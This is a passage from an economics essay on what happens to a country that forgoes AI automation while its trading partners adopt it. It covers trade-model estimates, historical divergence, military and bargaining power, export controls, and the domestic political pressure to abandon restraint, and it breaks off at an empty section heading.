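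Comin and Mestieri then put these patterns into a growth model. Average income in Western countries, a group that includes Japan, was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. By their calculation, the gap widened by a factor of 3.9, and differences in the spread of technology alone would have widened it by a factor of 2.9. So everything else, including trade, accounts for a further factor of only about 1.3. The late arrival of technology explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lighter use of it explains the divergence in the twentieth.

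Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why poor countries used new technology less, so trade may still have played a part. If cheap imports destroyed the workshops that would have adopted new machines, as Williamson argues, then trade caused some of the technology gap. But trade is unlikely to be the main cause, because the income gap kept widening between the First World War, when world trade collapsed, and the 1970s, when trade regained its earlier level.

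Most of what Mali lost relative to Britain therefore looks like income it never gained. A country that refuses AI would fall behind in the same way, and the historical record gives little reason to expect cheap imports to close the gap.

### What carries over to automation

Spending shares matter in the same way for AI automation. Chinese products made up only 1.3 percent of other countries' spending, but imports from all sources made up 13.5 percent in the median economy that Hsieh and Ossa studied. If most of the suppliers to a country that forgoes AI automation did automate, that country would be about ten times as exposed as the typical country was to China, and its possible gains and losses would grow accordingly.

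Automated economies could grow much faster than Britain did. British output per head in the mid-nineteenth century took almost sixty years to double, while an economy that grows 18 percent a year doubles in about four. In Japan, new mulberry trees took three years to bring into use for silkworms, and new tea bushes took four years to become fully productive. If automated economies grew that fast, a restraining country could plant a crop for export and find that prices had changed completely by the first full harvest.

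British machines transformed textiles and iron long before they transformed farming, and this imbalance raised the price of food and raw materials. Automation might likewise reach office work before farm work. If robots then took over farming and mining too, producers of food and minerals would lose much of the advantage their predecessors had for most of a century.

Past laggards also adopted the new technology eventually. Some of Mali's income growth came from trucks and telephones used in Mali, and a country that permanently kept AI out of its own production would forgo the equivalent. Long-run growth in poor countries is therefore a weak guide to how such a country would fare. The Japanese figures are a better guide, but they cover a single opening to trade, and Japan did not keep refusing the new methods. Its government began sending delegations abroad and inviting foreign engineers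 in the mid-1870s, less than twenty years after the ports opened.

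## What current models predict for countries that do not adopt AI

Japan traded freely with industrial economies in the 1860s, before it had adopted their methods, but no historical case completely isolates the effect of trade. A simulation can isolate it by switching AI off in one country and leaving it on everywhere else. Filippucci and colleagues did this for each country in turn. In their simulations, AI in the rest of the world adds about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head in the median OECD country over ten years. By the end of the decade, real income per head is about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI anywhere, or $150 a year for someone earning $50,000.

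When every country adopts AI, gains in the central scenario range from 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, or roughly 1 to 10 percent over the decade. In this model, trade with adopters makes the typical non-adopter only slightly richer in absolute terms.

### How the experiment works

The calculation starts with the productivity gain in each sector of each country, which is a product of three numbers:

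$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{gain per task} \times \text{share of tasks exposed to AI} \times \text{rise in adoption}$$

The gain per task is 30 percent, based on experiments in work such as programming and customer service. If AI could help with half of a sector's tasks and the share of firms using it rose by 40 percentage points, the sector's productivity would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. Over ten years, the projected gains range from about 1 percent in manual industries such as farming and fishing to more than 10 percent in finance and IT services.

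In a summary of the study, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that only about 4 percent of firms in the average OECD country used AI in their core business in 2024, ranging from 0.2 percent in Mexico to 7 percent in Ireland. The central scenario assumes that AI then spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. Adoption does not rise in a country that abstains, so its own productivity does not change.

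These productivity gains go into a trade model with 76 countries and a bloc for the rest of the world, each with 45 sectors. OECD tables for 2019 supply the starting pattern of who buys what from whom, including parts and materials. Workers can move between sectors within a country, but capital stays where it is. Buyers treat the same product from different countries as substitutes, and they switch much more readily between oil suppliers than between carmakers. When AI makes foreign banks more productive, their prices fall and customers move to them. The model then solves for the prices and wages at which every market clears again.

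To show where a country's gain comes from, the study splits it into three parts. For country *m*, and for small changes,

$$\Delta\ln W_m=\underbrace{\sum_i \omega_{im}\,\Delta\ln A_{im}}_{\text{domestic contribution}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c\neq m}\sum_i \omega_{ic}\,\Delta\ln A_{ic}}_{\text{foreign contribution}}+\text{allocation effect}$$

*W* is real income and *A* is the productivity of sector *i* in country *c*. The weight ω measures how much of country *m*'s consumption depends on that sector, directly or through supply chains. A German who buys a Turkish car made with Chinese steel benefits from better steelmaking in China, and this benefit counts as part of Germany's foreign contribution.

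The domestic contribution is zero for a country that does not adopt AI. The foreign contribution is what its people would gain from cheaper imports if their earnings did not fall. The allocation effect covers changes in those earnings. Suppose Turkish plastics firms do not use AI but their competitors do. The Turkish firms lose customers at home and abroad, some of their workers move to other jobs, and Turkish incomes fall relative to incomes elsewhere.

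For most countries, the allocation effect nearly cancels the foreign contribution. Even in slow adopters such as Latvia, Greece, Mexico and Colombia, cheaper imports are worth about 1 to 1.5 percent of income over ten years. A typical country that did not adopt AI would keep only 0.3 percent of income, losing at least 70 percent of the benefit to foreign competition.

### Which countries lose most by abstaining

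Ireland and Luxembourg gain the most from cheaper imports, at 3 to 4 percentage points each. These must be ten-year totals, since the largest gain for any country from all sources together is 0.95 points a year, so the gain from cheaper imports is 0.3 to 0.4 points a year. About 40 percent of Ireland's imports and three-quarters of Luxembourg's come from the sectors that AI improves most: finance, IT, telecommunications, publishing, and professional services such as law and consulting.

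Without adopting AI, Ireland would keep a gain of 0.14 points a year, more than four times the median, while Luxembourg would keep only 0.03. The difference probably comes from their exports. The services that fall in price make up about 40 percent of Ireland's exports and three-quarters of Luxembourg's. As these prices fall, Luxembourg loses about nine-tenths of its gain from imports, while Ireland loses between half and two-thirds.

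The United Kingdom and Israel also earn about 40 percent of their export income from these services, the United Kingdom largely from finance and Israel from IT. But the services make up a smaller share of their imports than of their exports, so both countries sell more of what AI makes cheaper than they buy. Each would lose about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness, a quarter of what it would gain by adopting AI. This is a mild form of the case that worried Samuelson, in which a trading partner gets better at producing what the home country exports.

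Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia lose for another reason. AI improves mining and drilling much less than banking, but buyers hardly care whose oil or ore they get, so even a small cost advantage elsewhere takes away many sales. This prediction differs from the earlier argument that minerals are among the safest exports for a restraining economy, because AI in the model lets foreign mines produce more without any deposit running short, and the world economy grows too slowly for demand for metals to surge. If automated economies were building machines at an explosive rate, the same countries could be among the largest winners.

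Mexico and Colombia would lose little by abstaining, because they are not expected to adopt much AI. The study projects that 2 to 10 percent of firms in such countries will have adopted it by 2034, depending on the scenario. Their total gains are near the bottom of the range, and at least half of those gains come from abroad. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds a similar pattern in records of actual AI use up to February 2026. In developing economies, a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value from using AI, so a ban there would at first affect few people directly.

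That could change if firms learn about AI from their foreign suppliers. In a separate simulation where this learning is strong, Filippucci and colleagues find that Mexico's gain triples because of its close trade links with the United States. A country that forgoes AI would miss this gain too, and would miss out on more as its neighbours learned.

Official statistics miss many services that multinational companies supply through local branches, so the study also estimates the effect of including them. This makes the most difference for Ireland, Luxembourg, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. With these services included, trade alone gives these countries 4 to 20 percent of what they would gain by adopting AI, up from 0 to 14 percent. The higher figures may be too high for a country that restricts automation within its borders, since a strict policy would also forbid AI in the local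 offices of foreign firms.

Filippucci and colleagues conclude that countries cannot "free ride" on AI adoption abroad. They are right that the gains would be small, but the median country would still gain. Their experiments have only one country abstain at a time. If many countries abstained together, each would have fewer cheap suppliers and fewer cheap competitors, so both the benefit from cheaper imports and the harm from competition would shrink.

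### Countries that adopt less

Other models cover countries that adopt AI but lag behind. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) simulates the world economy in 2040 with and without AI. If poorer countries do not catch up in digital technology, AI raises incomes by about 14 percent in high-income economies, 11 percent in middle-income economies and 8 percent in low-income ones. These figures are fifteen-year totals and measure real GDP, so they leave out any gain from better terms of trade.

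*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses an International Monetary Fund model that divides the world into eight regions. A region's productivity gain depends on how much of its work AI can affect, how well prepared the region is, and whether it has access to the technology. In the model, AI raises American GDP after ten years by 5.4 percent if the productivity gains are large and 1.8 percent if they are small. GDP in low-income countries rises by 2.7 and 0.9 percent in the same two cases.

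The table converts all these results to the same annual basis.

| Model and case | Measure | Total gain | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, high-income economies | GDP | 13.7% in 15 years | 0.86 |
| WTO, middle-income economies | GDP | 10.6% in 15 years | 0.67 |
| WTO, low-income economies | GDP | 7.6% in 15 years | 0.49 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, United States | GDP | 1.8% to 5.4% in 10 years | 0.18 to 0.53 |
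| Cerutti and colleagues, low-income countries | GDP | 0.9% to 2.7% in 10 years | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, all countries adopt | Real income | about 1% to 10% in 10 years | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, median country abstains | Real income | about 0.3% in 10 years | 0.03 |

Low-income countries in the WTO's simulation use AI themselves, so their 7.6 percent gain does not measure what a poor country gets from other countries' AI. The gain rises to 11 percent if they close half of the gap in digital infrastructure, and to 15.3 percent if they also become nearly as productive as the leading countries at the tasks AI performs, which is more than rich countries gain in the same scenario.

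These countries gain little from getting better at producing AI, however. The WTO explains that AI services are easy to import, so a country can use AI without making it. An economy that forgoes AI automation therefore loses little income by lacking an AI industry, and nearly all of its lost income comes from keeping AI out of ordinary firms.

Cerutti and colleagues model a case closer to non-adoption, in which export restrictions halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. The American gain is then more than three times the gain in low-income countries, instead of twice. If the American gain stays near 5.4 percent after ten years, the low-income gain falls from 2.7 percent to less than 1.8. Losing the other half of the productivity gain might reduce it by the same amount again, to less than 0.9 percent. This extrapolation is crude, but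 it also suggests that most of the benefit comes from a country's own use of AI.

In the same model, little of the benefit reaches other countries through trade because imports from the sector that AI improves most are worth only 1.5 to 3.1 percent of GDP, depending on the region. If the prices of these imports fell by 10 percent, the saving would be at most about 0.3 percent of income. AI also greatly improves services such as American education and health care, but these are mostly nontraded. In the simulation, the savings lower the general price level in rich countries, and their currencies may lose value against those of poorer countries. A stronger currency helps a non-adopter's tourists and students abroad more than people who stay at home.

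Later work supports the prediction of a gap between leaders and laggards but does not test the role of trade. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a December 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that many emerging economies gain less from AI in the short run because they have fewer of the industries that it helps and are less prepared to use it.

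### What would change if growth were explosive

In all these models, AI has a modest economic effect. Even in the most favourable WTO scenario, it adds only 13.2 percent to world GDP in fifteen years. An economy growing 18 percent a year, the rate used earlier for full automation, would grow that much in about nine months. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) describes the WTO scenario in more detail.

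Scaling the OECD result up in proportion gives a rough idea of what a larger shock might do. The median non-adopter gains 0.03 percentage points a year when the leading adopters gain 0.95. If the leaders gained 18 points instead, the non-adopter would gain about 0.6 points a year, or some 6 percent over a decade. The growth-over-σ rule gives larger gains at σ = 4, of 4.5 percent a year when every good can cross borders and 1.35 percent a year after allowing for nontraded goods.

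But effects of this kind are not proportional to the price change. Suppose home produces 50 units each of two goods and spends half its income on each. If AI abroad makes one good 10 percent more expensive relative to the other, home sells some of the dearer good to buy more of the cheaper one, and its real income rises by 0.1 percent. If the relative price changes tenfold, its real income rises by 74 percent, whichever good becomes dearer. The gain comes from rearranging purchases, which helps little when relative prices have barely changed. A country that starts out exporting the good that gets cheaper loses at first, and gains only if the price falls far enough for the country to start importing that good.

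So the near-cancellation in the OECD experiment may be partly a result of the small shock. Large changes in *relative* prices would help home more than proportionally. The AI in the model improves banking perhaps ten times as much as fishing, but full automation, where machines can do every task, might close that gap. Equal progress in every sector would leave home with almost no gain, as in the machines-and-food example.

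Bottlenecks benefit a country that does not adopt AI. In the OECD model, inputs from different sectors are very hard to substitute for one another, with elasticities between 0.05 and 0.2. A carmaker that gets cheaper software still needs the same amount of steel. The faster AI improves some inputs, the scarcer the others become, and the country can charge more if it supplies them. With explosive growth this effect could be very large, until robots can produce the scarce inputs too.

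All these simulations are weaker in how they handle substitution between countries. The OECD model assumes that each country's version of a product remains somewhat different, so a non-adopter can lose sales, but there will always be some demand for British banking as distinct from American banking. AI good enough to produce explosive growth could probably copy most such differences, which would make the competitive losses larger. Filippucci and colleagues note that their choice of elasticities can affect the size of their results when countries differ sharply in adoption, as they do in the non-adoption experiment. Cerutti and colleagues assume much less substitution, with an elasticity between regions of 1.5 for most goods and 0.6 for AI-intensive ones. At 1.5, the growth-over-σ rule implies that two-thirds of world growth would pass to a non-adopter if everything were tradable, so the choice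 of elasticity matters a great deal once growth is fast.

The OECD model also leaves out the profits of AI companies, because it assumes that competition will pass the savings from AI on to customers. If a few companies kept much of the savings as profit, a restraining economy's import prices would fall less. However, its exporters would also face weaker competition, because their rivals would have to pay more for AI. For the median country, the gain from cheaper imports and the loss from stronger competition nearly cancel in the model. Both would shrink, and so would the small net gain. The United Kingdom might be better off than in the model, since its losses come from price competition in finance. With explosive growth, these profits could become a large part of world income, and whether the restraining economy owned shares in the AI companies would matter far more.

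The effect of using trade data from 2019 is less obvious. Trade in services has probably grown since then, which would increase both the benefit from cheaper foreign services and the competition domestic firms face. New trade barriers reduce both. In an explosive boom, the 2019 trade pattern would soon be irrelevant because people would spend far more on whatever had become cheap. A country's gains and losses could both be much larger than a model using 2019 data would predict.

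Two omissions make the OECD result too pessimistic for a non-adopter. One is that AI may lower the cost of trade by translating contracts, preparing customs papers and planning shipments. The WTO projects that AI will increase world trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, with about half of the increase coming from lower trade costs. A country that does not adopt AI would share in the savings made by its partners' exporters and shipping firms, even if its own customs officers did not use AI.

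The model also omits new products, which mattered a lot to Japan after 1859. It has a fixed list of 45 sectors in which existing goods get cheaper, so it cannot represent a drug that cures a disease nobody could treat before.

The OECD model keeps each country's capital in its own sectors and accounts for investment afterwards with a fixed multiplier of 1.5. It therefore omits the outflow of savings described earlier, which would lower wages in the country that forgoes AI but enrich its savers.

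These points make the 0.03 figure a poor forecast for a world of explosive growth. The most important unknown is whether automation would improve some goods much more than others. If it did, a non-adopter could gain many times more than the model predicts, especially if it sold something scarce. If machines soon did everything equally well and could imitate any product, the OECD result might be about right or even too optimistic.

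### Higher prices during the building boom

The simulations compare the world before AI with the world ten or fifteen years later. During those years, the automated economies have to build data centres, power stations and chip factories, and they buy the materials on the same markets as everyone else.

The WTO projects that by 2040 AI will raise the production of electronic equipment by up to 40 percent and of electricity by up to 21 percent. World trade in the goods needed for AI, from raw materials to semiconductors, was already worth 2.3 trillion dollars in 2023. These figures do not predict prices, which will depend on how quickly supply can grow. A new chip factory takes years to build. If demand from data centres grows faster than chipmakers can add capacity, the chips in phones, cars and hospital scanners will also become more expensive, including in countries that have no data centres.

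Cerutti and colleagues find a similar sequence for prices in general. Inflation rises modestly at first because firms invest, and households expecting higher incomes spend more, before AI has increased what the economy can produce. It falls later, once the extra capacity is in place. A non-adopter buying from these economies would face the higher prices first, without expecting rapid income growth of its own.

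Losses from higher import prices can easily outweigh the gains in the OECD experiment. Suppose a country spends 2 percent of its income on imported electronics. If their prices rise by 15 percent, it loses about 0.3 percent of its income, as much as the median non-adopter gains from foreign AI in ten years. The loss lasts only until factories catch up with demand, but that could take several years.

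Some economies that forgo AI would still profit from the boom, such as those that sell copper or make components by established methods. A country that sells office services and buys hardware is in the worst position. India earns nearly 30 percent of its export income from the five groups of services most exposed to AI. Filippucci and colleagues project a gain of 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year for India, but they assume that Indian firms adopt AI quickly.

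Suppose a country exports IT services worth 5 percent of its income and does not adopt AI. If competition from AI lowers the price of those services by 10 percent and the electronics it imports become 15 percent more expensive, it loses about 0.8 percent of its income. Electronics will become cheaper again when the new chip factories open, but the price of its IT services probably won't recover, because competition from AI will continue.

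## Why a richer country can still become weaker

Military strength depends on how a country's forces compare with its neighbours', so doubling its stock of tanks gives it little protection against a neighbour that now has ninety times as many. Doubling its stock of tractors, by contrast, means it can grow more food whatever its neighbours do.

In one of the earlier growth examples, trade makes home about three times richer in 25 years while its share of world income falls 29-fold. Suppose home and one automated economy both start with an income of 100 and always spend 3 percent of their income on defence. The automated economy grows at the world rate of 18 percent a year.

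| Year | Home's income | Partner's income | Home's defence budget | Partner's defence budget | Share of income home needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 125 | 246 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 6% |
| 10 | 157 | 605 | 4.7 | 18 | 12% |
| 15 | 196 | 1,488 | 5.9 | 45 | 23% |
| 25 | 308 | 9,002 | 9.2 | 270 | 88% |

Home's defence budget triples, but the partner's ends up almost as large as home's income. By then the partner can match home's defence budget with 0.1 percent of its income. Total spending over the period also matters, because weapons last for years. By that measure the partner spends only about 11 times as much as home, but half of the partner's spending comes in the last four years, so its weapons are also much newer.

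Home's larger budget also buys less than it seems to. Wages have tripled along with income, so 3 percent of income still pays for the same number of soldiers. Home can afford three times as many imported weapons, but only if other countries will sell them.

Trade raises the price of whatever resource a country has in abundance, and if its army needs that resource, the country becomes richer but harder to defend. Rowe (1999) argues in *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* that trade strained European armies in this way. Britain, which relied on volunteers, doubled recruits' net pay in the second half of the nineteenth century, but civilian wages stayed higher. From 1910 to 1913 the army needed 34,000 recruits a year and found an average of 28,577, even though it had lowered the minimum height from 5 feet 8 inches in 1861 to 5 feet 3 inches by 1914.

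Rowe calls this evidence preliminary. At that time every European power needed soldiers, because machines could not yet move an army around a battlefield. An automated economy could use robots instead, so only home would be short of recruits. Home could let its armed forces automate, but it would probably have to import most of their equipment.

### Where income is a poor guide to power

A country that can destroy an attacker's cities can deter it without matching its military budget. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 2000 that nuclear weapons decisively change how some states provide for their security. To deter an attack, home needs enough warheads to retaliate after a first strike. That number does not rise just because its partner gets richer, but it does rise if the partner learns to find home's submarines or shoot down its missiles, which a far richer and more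 advanced country might do. Nuclear weapons are also little use in a trade dispute, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs.

Geography can offset some of the difference in spending. Seas and mountains protect some countries, and Rowe notes that a state can use vast territory for defense. If an attacker needs five times the defender's resources to win, then on the figures in the table, home could stay safe for about twelve years while still spending only 3 percent of its income. After 25 years, however, the partner would have almost six times the resources it needed to win.

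Home can also rely on allies. An alliance of only restraining economies would help little, because their shares of world income would all fall together. An automated ally could protect home much better, but home would then depend on that ally's goodwill.

### Absolute and relative gains

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a country should worry when a deal makes it richer but benefits its partner more. Realists say it should, because no authority above states protects them or enforces their promises, a condition realists call anarchy. A friendly partner may become hostile and turn its wealth into military force, so a state may reject a deal that would benefit both sides.

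Waltz set out this view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended it against liberal institutionalists, who believe that international institutions can help states cooperate despite anarchy. Grieco expressed the value of a deal to a state as

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds the gap. In the table, home's income rises by 208 and its partner's by about 8,900. If home counted both as the results of trade, it would reject the deal as soon as *k* exceeded about 0.024.

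But most of the partner's growth comes from automation and would happen even if home didn't trade with it. Home should therefore judge the trade against what would happen if it refused. In the machines-and-food example, the very large partner gains nothing from trade. If trade ended, the partner's index would stay at 1,580 while home's fell from 158 to 50, widening the gap from 10-fold to 32-fold. So when the partner is very large, concern about relative position is a reason for home to keep trading.

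A partner that gains from trade can get the same goods with fewer resources and use the rest for its armed forces, which is good for its allies and bad for its adversaries. Gowa (1989), in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, calls such effects security externalities.

Suppose home exports 30 percent of its income after 25 years, and the partner's gain is worth a tenth of what it buys. Trade then frees resources for the partner worth 3 percent of home's income, as much as home's entire defence budget. Even if the partner spent all of this on its military, its defence budget would rise by only about 3 percent. By refusing to trade, home would give up a great deal of income and only slightly slow its partner's arming.

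Trade can also change how much countries want to arm. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017, *Trading with the Enemy*) show in a model that trade between adversaries weakens each side's incentive to arm, for any given level of arming by the other. Both waste less on conflict if they have a similar mix of resources, but trade can lead one of them to arm more if their mixes differ enough. An economy with few robots and one with many are probably closer to the case where resources differ.

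Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter less when there are many states. Suppose a deal gives home 1 and its partner 2. If they are the only two countries, home falls behind by 1. If eight other countries are outside the deal, home falls behind one country and moves ahead of eight. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument, and Snidal offers a further proof that does not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still thought the analysis relied on two inaccurate assumptions.

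The number of separate automated powers matters most for a country that forgoes automation. If only two powers had automated and either could threaten it, moving ahead of eight other slow-growing countries would do little for its security.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. In Powell's model, states want only to be better off themselves. But if a country would lose little enough by fighting, it can use a larger gain today to attack tomorrow, so its partner's smaller gain can turn into a loss. If countries would lose too much by using force, they can accept the deal and ignore the gap. Grieco found this model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, agrees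 with Powell that the usual debate confuses cause and effect, because states' concern about relative gains depends on how secure they are.

Full automation could make the partner either less or more willing to use force. After 25 years home's income is only 3.4 percent of the partner's, so an occupation would lose money if it cost the partner more than that share of its own income each year. But a robot army would put fewer of the partner's people at risk, so its voters might object less to using force.

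According to Powell (1996), war becomes more likely when the division of benefits between states no longer matches the distribution of power. Suppose home and its partner were equally strong when they agreed to split a fishing ground worth 100 equally. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its income, then 25 years later the partner can expect to gain about 97 by fighting. If the war would cost the partner 20, it will demand at least 77, and home has to give up 27 of its 50 to keep the peace. Becoming weaker therefore reduces home's absolute income even if there is no war.

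### Dependence on a partner's goods

A trading partner can also put pressure on the home country without threatening force. Albert Hirschman showed in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that any government can stop trade at its own border, and that the more another country gains from that trade, the more it will concede to keep it. The economist Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's central idea, the "influence effect", as a dominant state arranging its trade so that disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Liu and Yang (2025) build on this work in *International Power* and find that countries adjust their trade to increase their power when worsening relations lead them to expect disputes.

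A restraining economy is especially vulnerable to this pressure because its income without trade does not grow as its gains from trade do. If trade ended, home would lose about two-thirds of its real income when its real income index is 158, and about nine-tenths when the index is 500.

The loss would be larger at first, because home has only farm workers and would get no new machines until some of them had changed jobs. Home could insure itself by keeping 20 of its 100 work hours in machine-building. At a price of 10 machines per unit of food, this would lower its index from 158 to 130, or by 18 percent. If trade then stopped, home would immediately have 20 machines and 80 units of food, giving an index of 40, not far below the 50 it would eventually reach on its own.

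The automated economy can use its power over home without stopping trade. Suppose its government taxes exports of machines so heavily that home gets 2 machines for a unit of food instead of 10. Home's index falls from 158 to 71, but home keeps trading because without trade its index would be 50. For every 100 hours that home works, the automated economy keeps 400 machines that it used to send abroad. It could instead leave the price at 10 machines and ask for a military base or a vote at the United Nations.

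The absolute gain from trade therefore depends partly on power. Competition among buyers kept the price near 10 machines, but a government that controls all exports to home can end that competition. Home's best protection is another automated economy that would offer 9 machines, as long as the two do not collude. Home also has some power if it sells a mineral its partners need and cannot easily replace.

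### Export controls

Governments already restrict sales of AI technology, including sales their own companies want to make. The United States limits China's access to the advanced chips needed to train leading AI models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have helped keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese rivals are finding ways to narrow the gap.

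China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026, and public consultation ran until November 15. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Global Times's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover the core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or essential government work. China's commerce ministry said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

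A restraining economy would lose little under this draft, because it does not want to install foreign AI. The draft would restrict deploying models abroad if they contain controlled technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Citizens of a restraining country could still buy finished translations or accounts from firms that use Chinese AI. They could also buy factory goods made with it, because the draft covers technology and not the goods it helps produce.

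Future controls could go further. AsiaOne also cites a July report that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If such limits raised the cost of AI services, a country that imports those services would pay more even if it never ran a model itself. The Chinese draft and the American chip controls show that a government will give up some export revenue for security, but they don't show that governments would withhold food, medicines or ordinary machines.

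### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

So far home has faced a partner growing at a steady 18 percent a year. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson considers growth that keeps speeding up. Once AI can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. The essay illustrates this with

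$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* sets the speed. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40, the larger bloc has 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. The equation cannot hold forever, since it reaches infinite output at a finite date, but a country would not need infinite output to dominate the others.

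Whether an economy is large enough to outgrow the others depends on which countries trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could outgrow it if they traded freely among themselves. A country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

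Even the leading bloc depends on outsiders. No country makes everything that modern production needs, and advanced chips require specialised machines and parts from many places. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leading bloc would still have more than half of what was left, so it could threaten to end trade unless others accepted terms that kept it ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell.

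The harm from such a loss depends on how fast the economy grows. If output fell to a third of its former level, an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, but one growing 18 percent a year would need more than six years. A government that faced elections might find either wait too long. The threefold loss is an illustration, not an estimate.

Davidson finds another objection more convincing: other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China once grew much faster than the United States by adopting methods that others had already developed. If the leader sells AI services abroad, foreigners can train their own models on the answers, and a buyer can take apart a chip or robot to see how it works. The leader's companies also have good reason to sell, because AI is worth more when it can direct factories and workers, and most of these are in other countries.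 Robots designed by American AI might well be built in German factories.

To stop this, a government would have to block sales its own companies want to make, and accept a lower income in return for a larger share of world income. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually coordinated effort. It could come from an American-led bloc that extended today's chip controls to stay ahead of authoritarian countries, from a similar bloc led by China, or from a small group that had seized power. Members of such a bloc would also have to trust one another, because a majority could later exclude the rest in the same way. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them.

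Copying might also be too slow to help. If AI makes invention a hundred times faster, while people in other countries still need months to understand each new product, their copies will be obsolete before they reach the market. Countries with good AI could copy much faster, but one that forgoes AI automation could do so only if it allowed AI in its laboratories.

The spread of automation technology therefore does not stop an economy that forgoes it from falling behind. That economy still benefits indirectly when other countries catch up, because it can then choose among more automated suppliers and no single one can set the price. It loses that protection if one bloc keeps its technology to itself.

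A lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country far ahead in technology might claim much of the rest, along with other resources in space. A country that had forgone AI automation could still raise its income by adopting it thirty years later, but other countries might already own the resources it needed to catch up.

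## What drives the pressure to abandon restraint

A country can give up restraint at any time, so the policy lasts only while the people who influence it still prefer it. They could change their minds because of falling real income, forgone income, or a loss of relative position that makes people in the country feel unsafe.

Cheap imports usually soften a fall in income. But they make up for only a little of the income a country forgoes by not automating, and they don't stop rivals from getting stronger. Whether trade can sustain restraint therefore depends on which of these losses governments respond to. The evidence is thin, but most of it points to forgone income and lost position relative to rivals.

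| Loss | Who feels it most | When pressure would rise | What the country would automate first | Effect of cheap imports | Other relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling income | Exporters, and workers who compete with imports | When export prices fall | Export industries | Usually relieve it | Compensation, new exports |
| Forgone income | Firms, finance ministries, people who could emigrate | As similar countries pull ahead, even if incomes at home rise | Whatever saves the most money | Relieve a small part | Shares in foreign AI companies |
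| Lost position | Defence ministries, diplomats | When a rival automates, even if incomes at home rise | The armed forces and their suppliers | None, or harm through dependence | Allies, nuclear weapons, joint restraint |

### Who would push for automation

Many people whose incomes fall would not ask for automation. In the earlier example of garments and office services, letting the home country's offices use AI would not have restored the skilled wages that AI abroad had cut. Those workers would do better to ask for a tariff, which is how the United States responded to Chinese competition.

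A tariff at home does not win back an exporter's customers abroad. If an accounting firm sells to foreign clients and all its rivals use AI, it has to automate, find other work or close. Falling income should therefore create pressure to automate mainly in countries that export what AI makes cheaper, such as Luxembourg (finance) and India (IT services).

Tshilidzi Marwala makes the strongest case for this motive in the United Nations University's *The Algorithm Divide*. Poor countries used to develop by selling goods made with cheap labour, then more advanced manufactures, and then services. Marwala expects automation to close off each of these routes and calls this a threat to developing countries' economic survival. He goes too far in claiming that comparative advantage is also collapsing. But a comparative advantage can be worth very little, and a government would struggle to explain that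 to voters after the country had lost its main export.

Firms that could save money by automating are a natural lobby for ending restraint. In the last stage of the garments example, an hour of AI work costs 1.9 abroad, home's workers earn 15 an hour and a garment costs 60 to make. A firm allowed to use AI for the one skilled hour in each garment could make it for about 47. It would keep the difference as profit until other firms copied it and competition for workers pushed wages up to about 19. Owners and workers would both gain from ending restraint, even though home's real income is already two-thirds higher than before AI.

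People can also respond to forgone income by leaving. As long as machines cannot do their work, nurses and electricians could earn much more in an automated economy, where richer customers compete for their time. If they left, the restraining country would lose the people its nontraded services depend on. Full automation would weaken this incentive to move, because foreign employers would need few workers. Some people might still move for better medicine or a share of the other country's public income, if it let them in.

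Defence ministries have little reason to be reassured by rising living standards at home. They would gain more from an agreement in which rival countries all restrained themselves and could check that the others complied. None would then fall behind, though all would still forgo income.

### How large forgone income could be

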